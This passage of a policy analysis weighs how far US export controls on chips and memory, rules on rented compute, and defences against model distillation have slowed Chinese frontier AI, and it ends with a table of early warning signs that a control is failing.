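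The best quantitative work on the other side starts from compute. An Institute for Progress analysis, summarised in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar figures but uses the term "drafting", from cycling, because followers also save effort by using methods the leader has already proved, buying the same training materials more cheaply and hearing about ideas through gossip. Saif Khan, a Washington analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

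The institute's result depends on how fast effective compute grows at the frontier. A 16-fold advantage equals 13 months only if that growth is about 13-fold a year. If it were 4-fold, the advantage would equal 24 months, and distillation or Chinese engineering would have to account for a much bigger shortfall.

Judging the controls themselves also requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies do want these chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, and that BIS returned the applications without action.

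An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so three million of them would roughly double ChinaTalk's April estimate of China's total, or add two-thirds to the institute's later one. Doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by 3.6 months if frontier compute grows tenfold a year, and by 6 months if it grows fourfold. That would eliminate most or all of the present lag, on the generous assumption that China uses the same share of the new chips for training as it does of the old ones.

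But scarcity may have made Chinese developers more efficient, as Hugging Face argues. If it made them 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, the 3.6 months shrink to 1.5, and if it made them twice as efficient, the controls gained no time. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from within Huawei that domestic firms have largely overcome the American curbs, though Huawei has an interest in saying so. Nobody has measured how much efficiency the controls caused, and some of it would have come anyway, since efficient models also save money for companies with plenty of chips.

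I think the controls have cut China's capacity by a lot and delayed its best models by a few months, though the evidence for the cut in capacity is much stronger. Anthropic argues that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it competes with the companies it wants to restrain.

The November rule might have provided a cleaner test, but in the same autumn Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation, and it says this cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the lag grows to nine months, as Tom's Hardware thinks it might, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

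### Signs that a control is failing

Benchmarks give late warning, because a model has to exist before anybody can test it. The lead times in this table are rough judgements.

| Sign | Control in trouble | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory production beats forecasts | Memory and equipment | A year or more before the models it makes possible |
| Officials approve most licences or read exemptions broadly | Rented chips | Months before |
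| Distillers' traffic recovers | Access to models | Weeks or months before |
| A leading model trains entirely on Chinese chips | Chips | At release, or earlier if it leaks |
| A new model shows traces of banned chips | Smuggling and renting | After release |
| An open model matches closed ones on secret tests | Several at once | After the capability has spread |

Memory is the earliest sign of whether the controls are working. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so an 11-fold gap in 2027 would mean the constraint was loosening a year earlier than forecast.

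Outsiders can observe licensing more easily. The November rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, and DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of this work is recommendation, the rule will cover much less long before any benchmark results change. Distillation is visible mainly to the companies whose models are targeted, which is a reason for them to publish regular figures. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months.

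Some signs of whether the controls work are ambiguous. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027. That could mean that Huawei's chips have become good enough, or that DeepSeek can't get better ones. The quality and cost of V5 will be better evidence than the choice of chip. Company claims also need checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

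Evidence from finished models comes too late to prevent anything, though it can show which route the controls failed to block. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled. Demonstrations of what the models can do come even later. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, based on security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 each.
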